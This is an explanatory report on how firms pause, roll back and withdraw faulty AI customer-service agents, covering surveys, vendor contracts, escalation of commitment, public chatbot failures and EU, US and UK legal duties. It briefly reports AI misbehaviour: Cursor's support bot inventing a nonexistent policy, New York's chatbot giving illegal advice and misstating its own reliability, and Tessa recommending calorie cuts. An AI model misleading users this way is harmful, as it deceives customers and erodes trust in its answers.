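Many firms in hazardous industries formally allow any worker to stop a job that looks unsafe, but workers do not always use this authority. SHRM's *Stopping Unsafe Work* lists being new to the job or crew, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues among the reasons. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

Permission to stop may matter less than having someone to take over the work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that a researcher spent at a water company, going out with six repair crews. Workers who operated alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They returned a job to the dispatch office, which could send a larger or better-equipped crew, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. Crews were more reluctant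 to stop when no replacement was available or when customers had no water.

Written rules had much less effect. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, a trackside repair that needed a rail observer. Crews ignored requirements they considered impossible, because the next crew would face the same problem.

This was one company, and its workers trusted their colleagues to take concerns seriously. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups in the liquefied gas industry and also concluded that stopping depends on working conditions as well as individual willingness. A billing clerk would be more likely to pause refunds if staff could take them over than if customers would have nobody to help them.

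### Error-budget policies

Under an error-budget policy, the product team agrees before any incident that once serious errors have used up the budget, it will release only fixes until the service is back within its limit. If the policy lets an executive grant exceptions, that executive can overrule the freeze, and the policy should name them.

Such a policy cannot replace the right to pause the agent, because the standard fault would take about a week to use up the billing firm's budget. It is more useful for limiting restarts, since a product team that has used up its budget cannot put a doubtful version back into service to meet a launch date.

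### A Friday evening at the billing firm

Suppose the firm gives the new version to all customers at noon on Friday, and the 400 extra errors it makes each day are all wrong refunds. By 6 p.m., when a support clerk notices several of them, the fault has caused about 100 wrong refunds.

Under a central-approval rule, the clerk can only report the problem. The shift supervisor opens a ticket, and at 7 p.m. the on-call engineer confirms the fault from the payment records. But only the operations director may stop the agent or change its version. If the director is on call, they might approve the rollback by 9 p.m. Otherwise the request waits until Monday morning.

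Under a local-pause rule, the clerk removes the refund tool at 6:10 p.m. The agent keeps answering questions and tells customers that staff will handle their refunds. The system alerts the on-call engineer, who confirms the fault and rolls back the agent at 7 p.m.

| Rule | Wrong refunds stop | Extra errors after 6 p.m. | Cost of those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pause | Friday, 6:10 p.m. | 3 | $600 |
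| Central approval, director on call | Friday, 9 p.m. | 50 | $11,000 |
| Central approval, no weekend cover | Monday, 9 a.m. | 1,050 | $236,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the lack of weekend cover. Putting the director on call would prevent about 95% of the errors that the local rule prevents, so a firm that does not trust its clerks to pause the agent can still avoid most of the harm.

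The rollback does not automatically restore the refund tool, because the fault could be in the tool, which both versions use. On Saturday at 9 a.m., the head of the billing service and a second engineer review the cause. They have the old version prepare ten refunds, which staff check before paying. If 40% of refunds were still wrong, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all ten were correct, so ten correct refunds are enough to restore the tool. An agent that got 5% of refunds wrong would still pass this test 60% of the time, so staff should keep auditing a sample.

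By then, about 625 refund requests have gone to staff or waited overnight, at a cost of about $3,750. The new version needs a fix and a fresh canary release before it returns.

### Surveys on who can halt an AI system

Many people who oversee AI in firms do not know how quickly they could stop it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps* (2026), 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting one down.

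In an earlier ISACA release (2026), 32% of respondents thought they could halt an AI system within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave a time therefore expected to do it within an hour. The 56% who did not know may include auditors whose engineering colleagues do, but a clerk who needs help on a Friday evening may not know whom to ask. Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. 28% named the board or executives, the most common answer, and 20% did not know.

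The other surveys come mostly from companies that sell AI or security products. Writer's survey covered 2,400 employees and executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *Is a backlash brewing?* (2026). Its press release reported that 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could pull the plug on a rogue agent. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) restated this more strongly, saying that 35% "couldn't immediately" do so.

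Surveys by two security companies suggest that most organisations cannot stop an agent automatically. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) reports that 21% of 459 organisations could automatically end a misbehaving agent's access. In a Salt Security survey with more than 380 responses, the figure was 17.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). A firm without an automatic stop may still have an engineer who can stop an agent in minutes. Sinch found that 74% of firms with a live agent had withdrawn one, which suggests that most can stop an agent eventually.

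Confusion about authority may be as common as missing technology. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, apparently for the consultancy Avanade. Some firms also lack a full list of their agents. In the *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) by WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, only 18% of organisations using or testing agents said their security team had listed and approved all of them.

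A firm could time how quickly it can stop the agent by holding a drill one evening in which a clerk is asked to pause a test copy. The drill would also expose two problems that AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns about: emergency contact lists often name people who have moved on, and firms sometimes store their emergency instructions in systems that depend on the agent's own infrastructure.

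### Agents run by an outside vendor

When a vendor runs the agent, the firm using it may have no technical way to trigger a rollback. The vendor may serve all its customers from one version, or may not keep the old one. The contract then determines whether the firm can demand an earlier version, and how soon.

Suppose the billing firm's contract requires the vendor to respond within four working hours, counted from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. If the firm reports a problem at 6 p.m. on Friday, the vendor has until 1 p.m. on Monday to respond, and the agent will have made about 1,120 more errors by then. The contract doesn't require the vendor to roll back the agent by that deadline.

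The firm can usually pause the agent without the vendor's help. If the agent issues refunds through the firm's payment system, the firm can revoke its access to that system. If customers reach the agent through the firm's website, the firm can send them to staff instead. The firm should test both methods before the agent goes live.

The contract should cover the remaining rights:

- **Pause.** The firm may stop the agent at any time without the vendor's consent, and owes no minimum fee for conversations the agent does not handle.
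- **Rollback.** The vendor keeps the previous version available for an agreed period, such as 90 days, and restores it within an hour of a request, including at weekends.
- **Veto.** The vendor may refuse a rollback only for a stated reason, such as a security flaw in the old version.
- **Restart.** The vendor may not return a withdrawn version to service until the firm agrees in writing.

The vendor should also notify the firm of each new version and record which version handled each conversation. Otherwise the firm may not know which version to ask for.

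A small customer may not be able to negotiate all of these terms. The right to pause the agent is the most valuable, because it limits the harm while the two companies argue about the rest. The vendor may also stop the agent, or lose access to the model behind it. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for any AI shutdown.

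## Commercial pressure and public backlash

People with the authority and means to stop a faulty system may still leave it running. In March 2024, reporters found that New York City's chatbot for small businesses was telling them they could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The city kept it online for another 22 months. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix the problems, and that an adviser compared the errors to those of early online maps. The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal or professional advice, but when the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

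### Why a faulty agent stays in service

One explanation is that a firm sees the savings every day and the harm much later. The billing agent saves $84,000 a day in staff time, but if a fault leads customers to dispute charges, about a third of the disputes will take more than a month to arrive. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to fit. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Ivanova (2025) reports that its chief executive admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that quality had suffered. New York fits less well, because the next mayor gave the chatbot's cost as a reason to close it. The city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the chatbot's foundations.

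Promises better explain when New York closed its chatbot. Adams had launched it himself, and in March 2024 the commissioner for small businesses told a panel that it had "garnered trust". His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had made no promises about it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. It was offline by 4 February 2026, about five weeks into his term. Mamdani also had a budget gap to close and a political reason to criticise Adams, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the promises mattered.

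Managers may also feel unable to stop an agent because the people who used to do the work have left. If the average billing conversation takes ten minutes, replacing the agent would require about 290 people on eight-hour shifts. The water crews in Havinga and colleagues' study were likewise reluctant to stop when nobody could take over. But an organisation can withdraw a system without replacements. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot, Tessa, offline two days before its human helpline was due to close. Fortune (2023) reported that it was unclear how NEDA would staff the helpline.

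Pricing per resolved case gives a vendor a reason to delay a rollback. In the earlier billing agent example, the new version offered customers a person less readily and left 2,240 more problems a day unsolved at full traffic. At $0.99 per resolution, it would also have earned the vendor between $200 and $1,600 more a day. None of the public cases below depended on this incentive, and Tessa's supplier, Cass, ran the chatbot for free.

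NEDA's case is good evidence for the last explanation, that each fault looks tolerable on its own. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in October 2022 the head of another charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The wording was quickly removed. Cass says it corrected another answer early in 2023, although NEDA's chief executive said she did not know about it. In May, Tessa advised a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day.

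A firm can guard against this by adding up the errors from all its open faults. Ten faults that each cause 40 serious errors a day would together double the billing agent's error rate, though a manager might reasonably postpone dealing with any one of them.

### Escalation of commitment

Researchers have studied similar decisions since the 1970s under the name escalation of commitment. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines it as a tendency to use past investment to justify further investment, despite new evidence that the decision may be wrong.

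Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed members of ISACA about projects that had escalated and projects that had not. They estimated that 30% to 40% of IT projects escalate to some degree. Escalated projects performed worse on budget, schedule and results than the others. One example was a California child-support system, which the state cancelled in 1997 after more than five years and $100 million of direct spending.

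Keil and colleagues tested four theories of why this happens. The last column applies each one to the billing firm.

| Theory | Why people continue | At the billing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | They want to show themselves and others that their first decision was sound | The manager who chose the agent defends it |
| Prospect theory | They take more risks when every option looks like a loss | The firm keeps paying for fixes in the hope of recovering what it has spent |
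| Agency theory | Their own interests differ from the firm's, and they know more than their superiors | A manager whose reputation depends on the agent keeps quiet about a bad audit |
| Approach avoidance | The goal attracts them more strongly as it seems to get closer | The team always needs just one more prompt change |

All four theories helped to distinguish the two kinds of project. The best predictor was the desire to finish a project that seemed nearly complete, which correctly classified more than 70% of each kind. A live agent has no finish date, but a team can always believe that the next version will solve the problem. New York labelled its chatbot a beta (trial) product, and after two years officials had no plans to end the trial.

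The evidence for self-justification is mixed. In an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, people dividing money between two divisions of an imaginary company gave the most to a previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves. The effect did not appear in some later experiments under very similar conditions. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people persist mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, and that this tendency fades when nobody is watching. Mattei also found that voters reward leaders who stay committed, so a politician may have good reason to defend a failing chatbot.

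Bad news may also fail to reach the person in charge. Keil and colleagues distinguish a "mum effect", in which staff hide problems from their superiors, from a "deaf effect", in which superiors hear about problems and discount them. New York's mayor had heard about the problems. Emergn, a consultancy that advises firms on AI and transformation projects, commissioned a survey of 700 senior leaders in the US and UK. Its *New global research finds organizations keep funding AI and transformation work* (2026) suggests that both effects are fairly common.

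| Statement about the leader's organisation | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Stopping an underperforming programme is normal | 30% |
| A programme continued only because of the money already spent | 24% |
| Senior leaders are reluctant to admit that an AI project has failed | 23% |
| Staff keep quiet about programmes they think are failing | 21% |
| People ignore or dismiss evidence of failure | 21% |

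The survey covered all kinds of large change programmes, and the ISACA survey covered all kinds of IT projects. Neither measured how long firms keep a faulty agent live.

Pressure could also distort a language model's decision about whether to stop an agent. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), models under simulated organisational and personal pressure gave about 69% of the money to failing divisions.

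Setting a limit in advance may help. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal*, cite earlier research in which people were less willing to escalate their commitment after a limit on resources was publicly announced. Emergn's chief executive, Alex Adamopoulos, told CIO Dive that a firm should be able to say at the start what a project is meant to prove, what would show that it works and what would make the firm stop. The billing firm could tell its board before the release that it will return to the old version if the audited serious-error rate is above 3% after 30 days. A manager who wanted to continue would then have to argue for an exception before the board.

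### The case for keeping a flawed agent

Keil and colleagues acknowledge that continuing is sometimes the right decision. People make mistakes too, and an agent that answers at 3 a.m. may help customers who would otherwise wait until morning. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* says that Klarna's assistant achieved better results than the human-only system it replaced, but this account comes from an investor and gives Klarna's side. Gergely Orosz, an independent technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He considered it limited but praised it for not inventing answers.

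Greg Carlucci, the Gartner analyst, also told Customer Experience Dive that firms will not discover some issues until customers use the tool. That is a good reason to start with a canary release, which limits the tool to a small share of customers, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault live for all customers.

The billing firm should decide by comparing the faulty version with whatever would replace it. The table uses the earlier costs of $6 for each conversation that staff handle, $225 for each serious error and $2,000 a day to run the agent. The firm doesn't yet know how often its staff make serious errors, so the table covers three possible rates.

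| Who handles the 20,000 conversations | Serious errors a day | Handling cost | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, with 30% passed to staff | 400 | $38,000 | $90,000 | $128,000 |
| Faulty version, with 30% passed to staff | 800 | $38,000 | $180,000 | $218,000 |
| Staff only, 1% error rate | 200 | $120,000 | $45,000 | $165,000 |
| Staff only, 2% error rate | 400 | $120,000 | $90,000 | $210,000 |
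| Staff only, 3% error rate | 600 | $120,000 | $135,000 | $255,000 |

If the firm has no earlier version to restore, pausing the faulty agent is cheaper than leaving it running only if staff make serious errors in fewer than about 2.2% of conversations. If the firm can restore an earlier version, doing so is cheaper than either option at all three staff error rates. Staff errors are therefore an argument against pausing the agent, but not against rolling it back.

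The cheapest option for the firm is not always the best for its customers. If staff have a 1% error rate, the old version saves $37,000 a day compared with using staff alone, but customers get 200 additional serious errors. The firm should show both figures to whoever decides.

Comparing an agent's error rate with that of staff can make staff look worse than they are, because agents usually keep the easy conversations and pass on the difficult ones. The firm can correct for this by sending a random sample of new conversations straight to staff. Auditors can then check those conversations and a random sample of the agent's against payment records, without knowing who handled each one. Telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one takes about 4,200 conversations from each group, or 840 hours of auditing in total at six minutes per conversation. A much smaller audit is enough to detect a large difference.

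New York published no such comparison, and its agency and auditors disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The agency put it above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) recalculated the rate using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

The auditors and the agency also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. The agency reported about 2.25%, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Users who rated an answer may have been unusually annoyed, so the true figure probably lies between the two. The city would have learned more from checking a random sample of answers than from either calculation.

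A fault can be unacceptable even when average results are good. Even if most of Tessa's users found it helpful, advice to cut calories could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder, and NEDA needed to remove that risk.

### Five public cases

Public criticism sometimes forces an organisation to act on a fault it had not addressed. Most of the systems in the best-known cases could only answer questions. An agent that can also issue refunds could do more damage before anyone publicised the fault.

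| Case | First known report | What the organisation did | Time taken | What it already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA | October 2022 | Took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023 | 7 to 8 months | At least one earlier complaint about diet advice |
| DPD, a UK parcel company | 18 January 2024 | Disabled the AI part of its chat | A few days at most | No earlier warning on record |
| New York City | 29 March 2024 | Closed the chatbot by 4 February 2026 | 22 months | Press tests, poor user ratings and an audit |
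| Cursor, a maker of programming software | 2025 | A co-founder publicly corrected the false answer | Within a week | No earlier warning on record |
| Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain | Early 2026 | Removed one script | Not published | The script was several years old |

None of these organisations is known to have carried out a rollback in the strict sense. NEDA and New York shut their chatbots down, DPD paused part of its service, and Woolworths removed one component. Cursor issued a correction after its support bot told customers that unexpected logouts were part of a new policy, which did not exist. Fortune reports that the story spread on Hacker News and Reddit and that some users cancelled their subscriptions.

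NEDA may have had a safer version of Tessa to return to. The researchers who designed Tessa had tested a chatbot that could give only pre-written replies, but in 2022 Cass added a feature that composed new ones. NEDA says nobody told it about the change, while Cass says the contract covered it. Restoring the tested version would have removed the new feature, but it might not have prevented the October 2022 snack advice, which Cass blames on a pre-written reply that Tessa's designers deny writing.

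Publicity made NEDA act faster. It had known of problems for months, but took Tessa down less than 24 hours after it received the May screenshots, which had also started a controversy on social media. In New York, similar publicity led the city to add disclaimers and improve some answers, but not to withdraw its chatbot. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The chatbot still stayed online until the city had a new mayor. A firm therefore cannot rely on public pressure to stop an agent that its managers are determined to keep.

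### Two reversals about jobs

The reversals at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Klarna were changes to staffing plans, not rollbacks, although both companies often appear in lists of failed AI projects.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, staff saw calls rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted an error, apologised and let the workers keep their jobs.

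The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts. Spread over 45 people, that is about nine calls each per working day, so the bot would have replaced 45 full-time jobs only if an average call took most of an hour. The pressure in this case came from employees, with little from customers. The employees could see the queues and could take their evidence to a tribunal.

Klarna's reversal on AI customer support was smaller than headlines suggested. The company had said its assistant did the work of 700 people, and it stopped hiring for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive said customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that Klarna had by then taken on two freelance support agents and was otherwise still not replacing employees who left. The assistant stayed in service. By August, Information Age was describing the change as Klarna rehiring staff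 it had replaced with chatbots.

### Which faults cause an outcry

News of a fault spreads most easily when a stranger can understand it from one screenshot. DPD's chatbot wrote a poem criticising the company and swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, who posted the exchange and got more than 25,000 likes, according to TechInformed. Beauchamp had contacted the chatbot about a missing parcel, which it could not help find. DPD disabled the AI over the swearing, but the parcel was still missing when Beauchamp spoke to ITV. A chatbot that can't trace parcels probably harms far more of a delivery company's customers than one that swears on request.

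Gizmodo tested Tessa before the shutdown and found that it also did not respond to simple prompts such as "I hate my body". For a service meant to support people with eating disorders, that could be as serious as bad diet advice, but it is less visible because there is no reply to quote.

Woolworths shows the opposite problem, in which a company removes something almost harmless. Its shopping assistant, Olive, talked about its "mother" when customers typed something that looked like a date of birth. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), business professor Uri Gal explains that the remarks seem to have come from scripts that people had written years earlier. Woolworths removed them after customer feedback. Further testing found wrong prices for basic items, a more serious fault because it could cost shoppers money. Gal does argue that a friendly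 persona has a drawback, because customers are more disappointed when it fails them.

The same pattern could distort a billing firm's priorities. Suppose its agent swears in one conversation in 100,000, or about once every five days. In those five days, the standard fault would cause 2,000 extra serious errors at full traffic, at a cost of $450,000. The chief executive might still see a screenshot of the swearing before learning of the errors, because a wrong balance looks ordinary.

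Customers often leave over ordinary faults. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. The most common main complaint was a bot that does not understand the customer (26%), ahead of long waits (23%). More than half would give an automated system no more than three minutes. Such frustration can eventually change the law, as it did with California's 15-minute rule, but legal change is far too slow to serve as a rollback trigger.

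When a post about a fault in a firm's agent spreads, the firm should first search its logs to find how often the fault occurs and which versions have it. If the fault is rare and harmless, a small correction is enough. The firm should then audit a random sample of ordinary conversations from the affected versions, because a change that let the agent swear, for example, may also have affected its answers about bills.

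### The cases nobody hears about

The public cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often backlash works or how long faulty agents usually stay live. Keil and colleagues similarly note that companies do not advertise failed software projects, so the famous ones may be a small part of the total. In Sinch's survey, about 1,160 respondents said their organisation had withdrawn an agent, and hardly any of those withdrawals are public.

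The record also leaves out firms that fixed a fault before anyone noticed, firms whose agents are still making mistakes that nobody has traced, and firms that ignored a loud complaint and turned out to be right. The last group matters most to a manager deciding how to respond to an angry post. Without it, every public complaint in the record looks like one that the firm should have acted on.

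## Legal duties to monitor, suspend and withdraw

As of December 2026, few laws specify when a firm must withdraw an ordinary support agent. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its duties to suspend or withdraw a faulty system start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A billing firm that built its own agent would be both, while one that bought an agent from a vendor would normally be only the deployer.

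The main duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

| Duty | What sets it off | Who must act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (Article 72) | Supplying a high-risk system | Provider | Throughout the system's life |
| Correct or withdraw (Article 20) | Reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Provider | Immediately |
| Suspend (Article 26) | Reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer | Notices go out without undue delay; the suspension has no separate deadline |
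| Report (Article 73) | A serious incident | Provider | Within 15 days of learning of it, 10 after a death, 2 after a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure failure |

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to write a monitoring plan and actively collect data on how the system performs, including data from deployers. A provider that only waited for complaints would probably not comply.

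The European Commission's *Article 20* lets a provider choose to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system. A rollback would count as a correction if the earlier version met the AI Act's rules.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator, and to suspend use of the system. Rolling back to an earlier version may not be enough, because the article does not specify whether that version counts as a different system. A cautious deployer would pause the agent until the provider confirms that the earlier version does not have the fault.

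None of the four articles requires a person to make the decision to stop an agent, so an automatic trigger could suspend it. But deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. A firm whose only authorised manager was away until Monday would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about how serious an incident must be, so two firms could reach different conclusions about the same fault. A deployer must tell the provider first. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the reporting, according to Freshfields'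 *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The European Commission's *Article 73* also bars a provider that has reported an incident from investigating it by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, unless the provider tells the authorities first. This rule covers investigations, so it should not delay a rollback, but an engineer could break it by editing the faulty prompt to see what happens. The firm should save the whole faulty version, including the prompt, settings and retrieved documents, before anyone changes it.

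### What applies in December 2026

Amendments that took effect six days before the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Articles 20 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

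The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define that category, so the two articles probably have little practical effect yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, which supports this reading, though a regulator could take a stricter view.

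Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Those reports go to regulators, so a firm that rents such a model cannot count on being warned.

Under the amending regulation, high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are exempt from those rules until their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether a new model or prompt counts as a significant change. A firm that updates its agent every week could therefore lose the exemption early, but freezing the agent to keep the exemption would mean giving up useful fixes.

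### Why a support agent is usually not high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because Annex III lists its purpose. A billing agent is unlikely to be a safety component, since the 2026 amendments exclude systems meant only to assist users or make service efficient.

Annex III covers some decisions about credit, insurance and public benefits, but not customer support in general. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of where the limits fall:

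| High-risk | Not high-risk under the same heading |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a loan | Helping a person complete a loan application |
| Producing a credit score that a telephone company uses to accept customers | Handling complaints after a loan decision |
| Setting the price of a person's health insurance | Deciding how much to pay on a health insurance claim |
| Deciding whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit | Choosing which official will assess the application |

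These categories do not closely follow the amount of money at stake. A wrong decision on a health insurance claim could cost a customer far more than a wrong telephone bill.

The billing agent answers questions and issues refunds, so it is outside these categories. That could change if the firm let it assess customers' creditworthiness for loans. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that one high-risk function can make the whole system high-risk. The firm could avoid this by keeping credit decisions in a separate system.

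Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also describes non-binding draft guidance for vendors of general-purpose agents. Their technical documents, marketing and contracts must all exclude high-risk uses, or the stricter duties will apply. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*.

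Some rules already cover ordinary agents. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, points out that the postponement did not affect transparency duties for AI that talks directly to people. A billing agent must therefore make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. EU data protection law also requires firms to report many leaks of personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk.

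The July amendments also make it easier to look for faults that affect one ethnic group or people with a particular health condition. A firm is now allowed, but not required, to use sensitive data to detect bias in any AI system if the bias could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The firm must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

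### Product liability and later updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, even if they were not at fault. Inside Privacy reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with it. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, the rules cover products put into circulation after 8 December.

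An EU directive binds private firms only through national law, and many countries are late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and another twelve countries as having draft laws.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through another company.

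A vendor that can change its agent remotely remains responsible for it after the sale. Rolling back quickly limits further harm but does not remove liability for harm already done. A rollback could also create a defect if it restored a version with a known security hole.

The directive would not help customers whose only loss was paying too much. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces the 2022 proposal, which limited damage to death or injury, harm to property, and loss of data. The adopted directive keeps those broad categories, none of which covers a wrong bill. A customer might have a claim if the agent closed the wrong account and erased their family photographs. The firm could reply that its agent is part of a service and not a product. Courts have yet to settle that question under the new rules.

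### Orders, state laws and bank guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on when a company must withdraw an AI system. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some of its orders require a company to stop using a system.

In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system wrongly matched customers to people on a watchlist, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The FTC also objected that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards.

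The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The company must also monitor any other automated biometric security system it later uses, and stop using that system if it cannot control the risks to customers. The order binds only Rite Aid, but it is a warning to other firms that a lack of monitoring can be part of the case against them.

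Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an accidental overcharge would not break it. The state attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, gave firms up to 90 days to report discrimination by a high-risk system. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, so a firm needs to check the current text and start date before relying on it. California's 15-minute rule on reaching a person starts in January 2027.

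In 2011 two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks to keep monitoring their models after release and compare predictions with actual outcomes. If a review found serious weaknesses, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them. This guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can criticise a bank for unsafe practices. Regulators can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank should use the latest version.

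### The United Kingdom, Singapore and voluntary standards

The United Kingdom has so far relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. Its data protection law lets people ask for human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. Its competition regulator can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Neither rule sets a deadline for withdrawing a faulty agent. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU's product liability rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

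Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that firms limit what an agent can access, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and release agents gradually while monitoring them. Under this approach, a firm could let the billing agent pay small refunds on its own but send large ones to staff.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations have a way to switch off a system that does not perform as intended, and that they make clear who is responsible for doing so. It sets no error rate at which to switch the system off and no deadline for doing it. A contract can make the framework binding between two companies, and a law can reward firms that follow it, as one in Texas does.

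### A test case with 300 overcharged customers

Suppose a new version of the billing agent overcharges 100 customers a day by $80 each. The firm learns of the fault on day three, when 300 customers have together paid $24,000 too much.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the overcharges? | Time limit | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 | Not yet in force | No, the agent is not high-risk | Immediate correction by providers; prompt notices by deployers | No |
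| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | In force, with little practical effect | No, for the same reason | Up to 15 days to report | No |
| EU product liability | New rules due by 9 December | No, the loss is purely financial | None for withdrawal | No |
| US and UK consumer law | Binding | Possibly, especially if the firm keeps the money | No general deadline for a rollback | No |
| Texas AI law | Binding | No, the firm did not intend a banned use | 60 days to fix a violation after notice | No |
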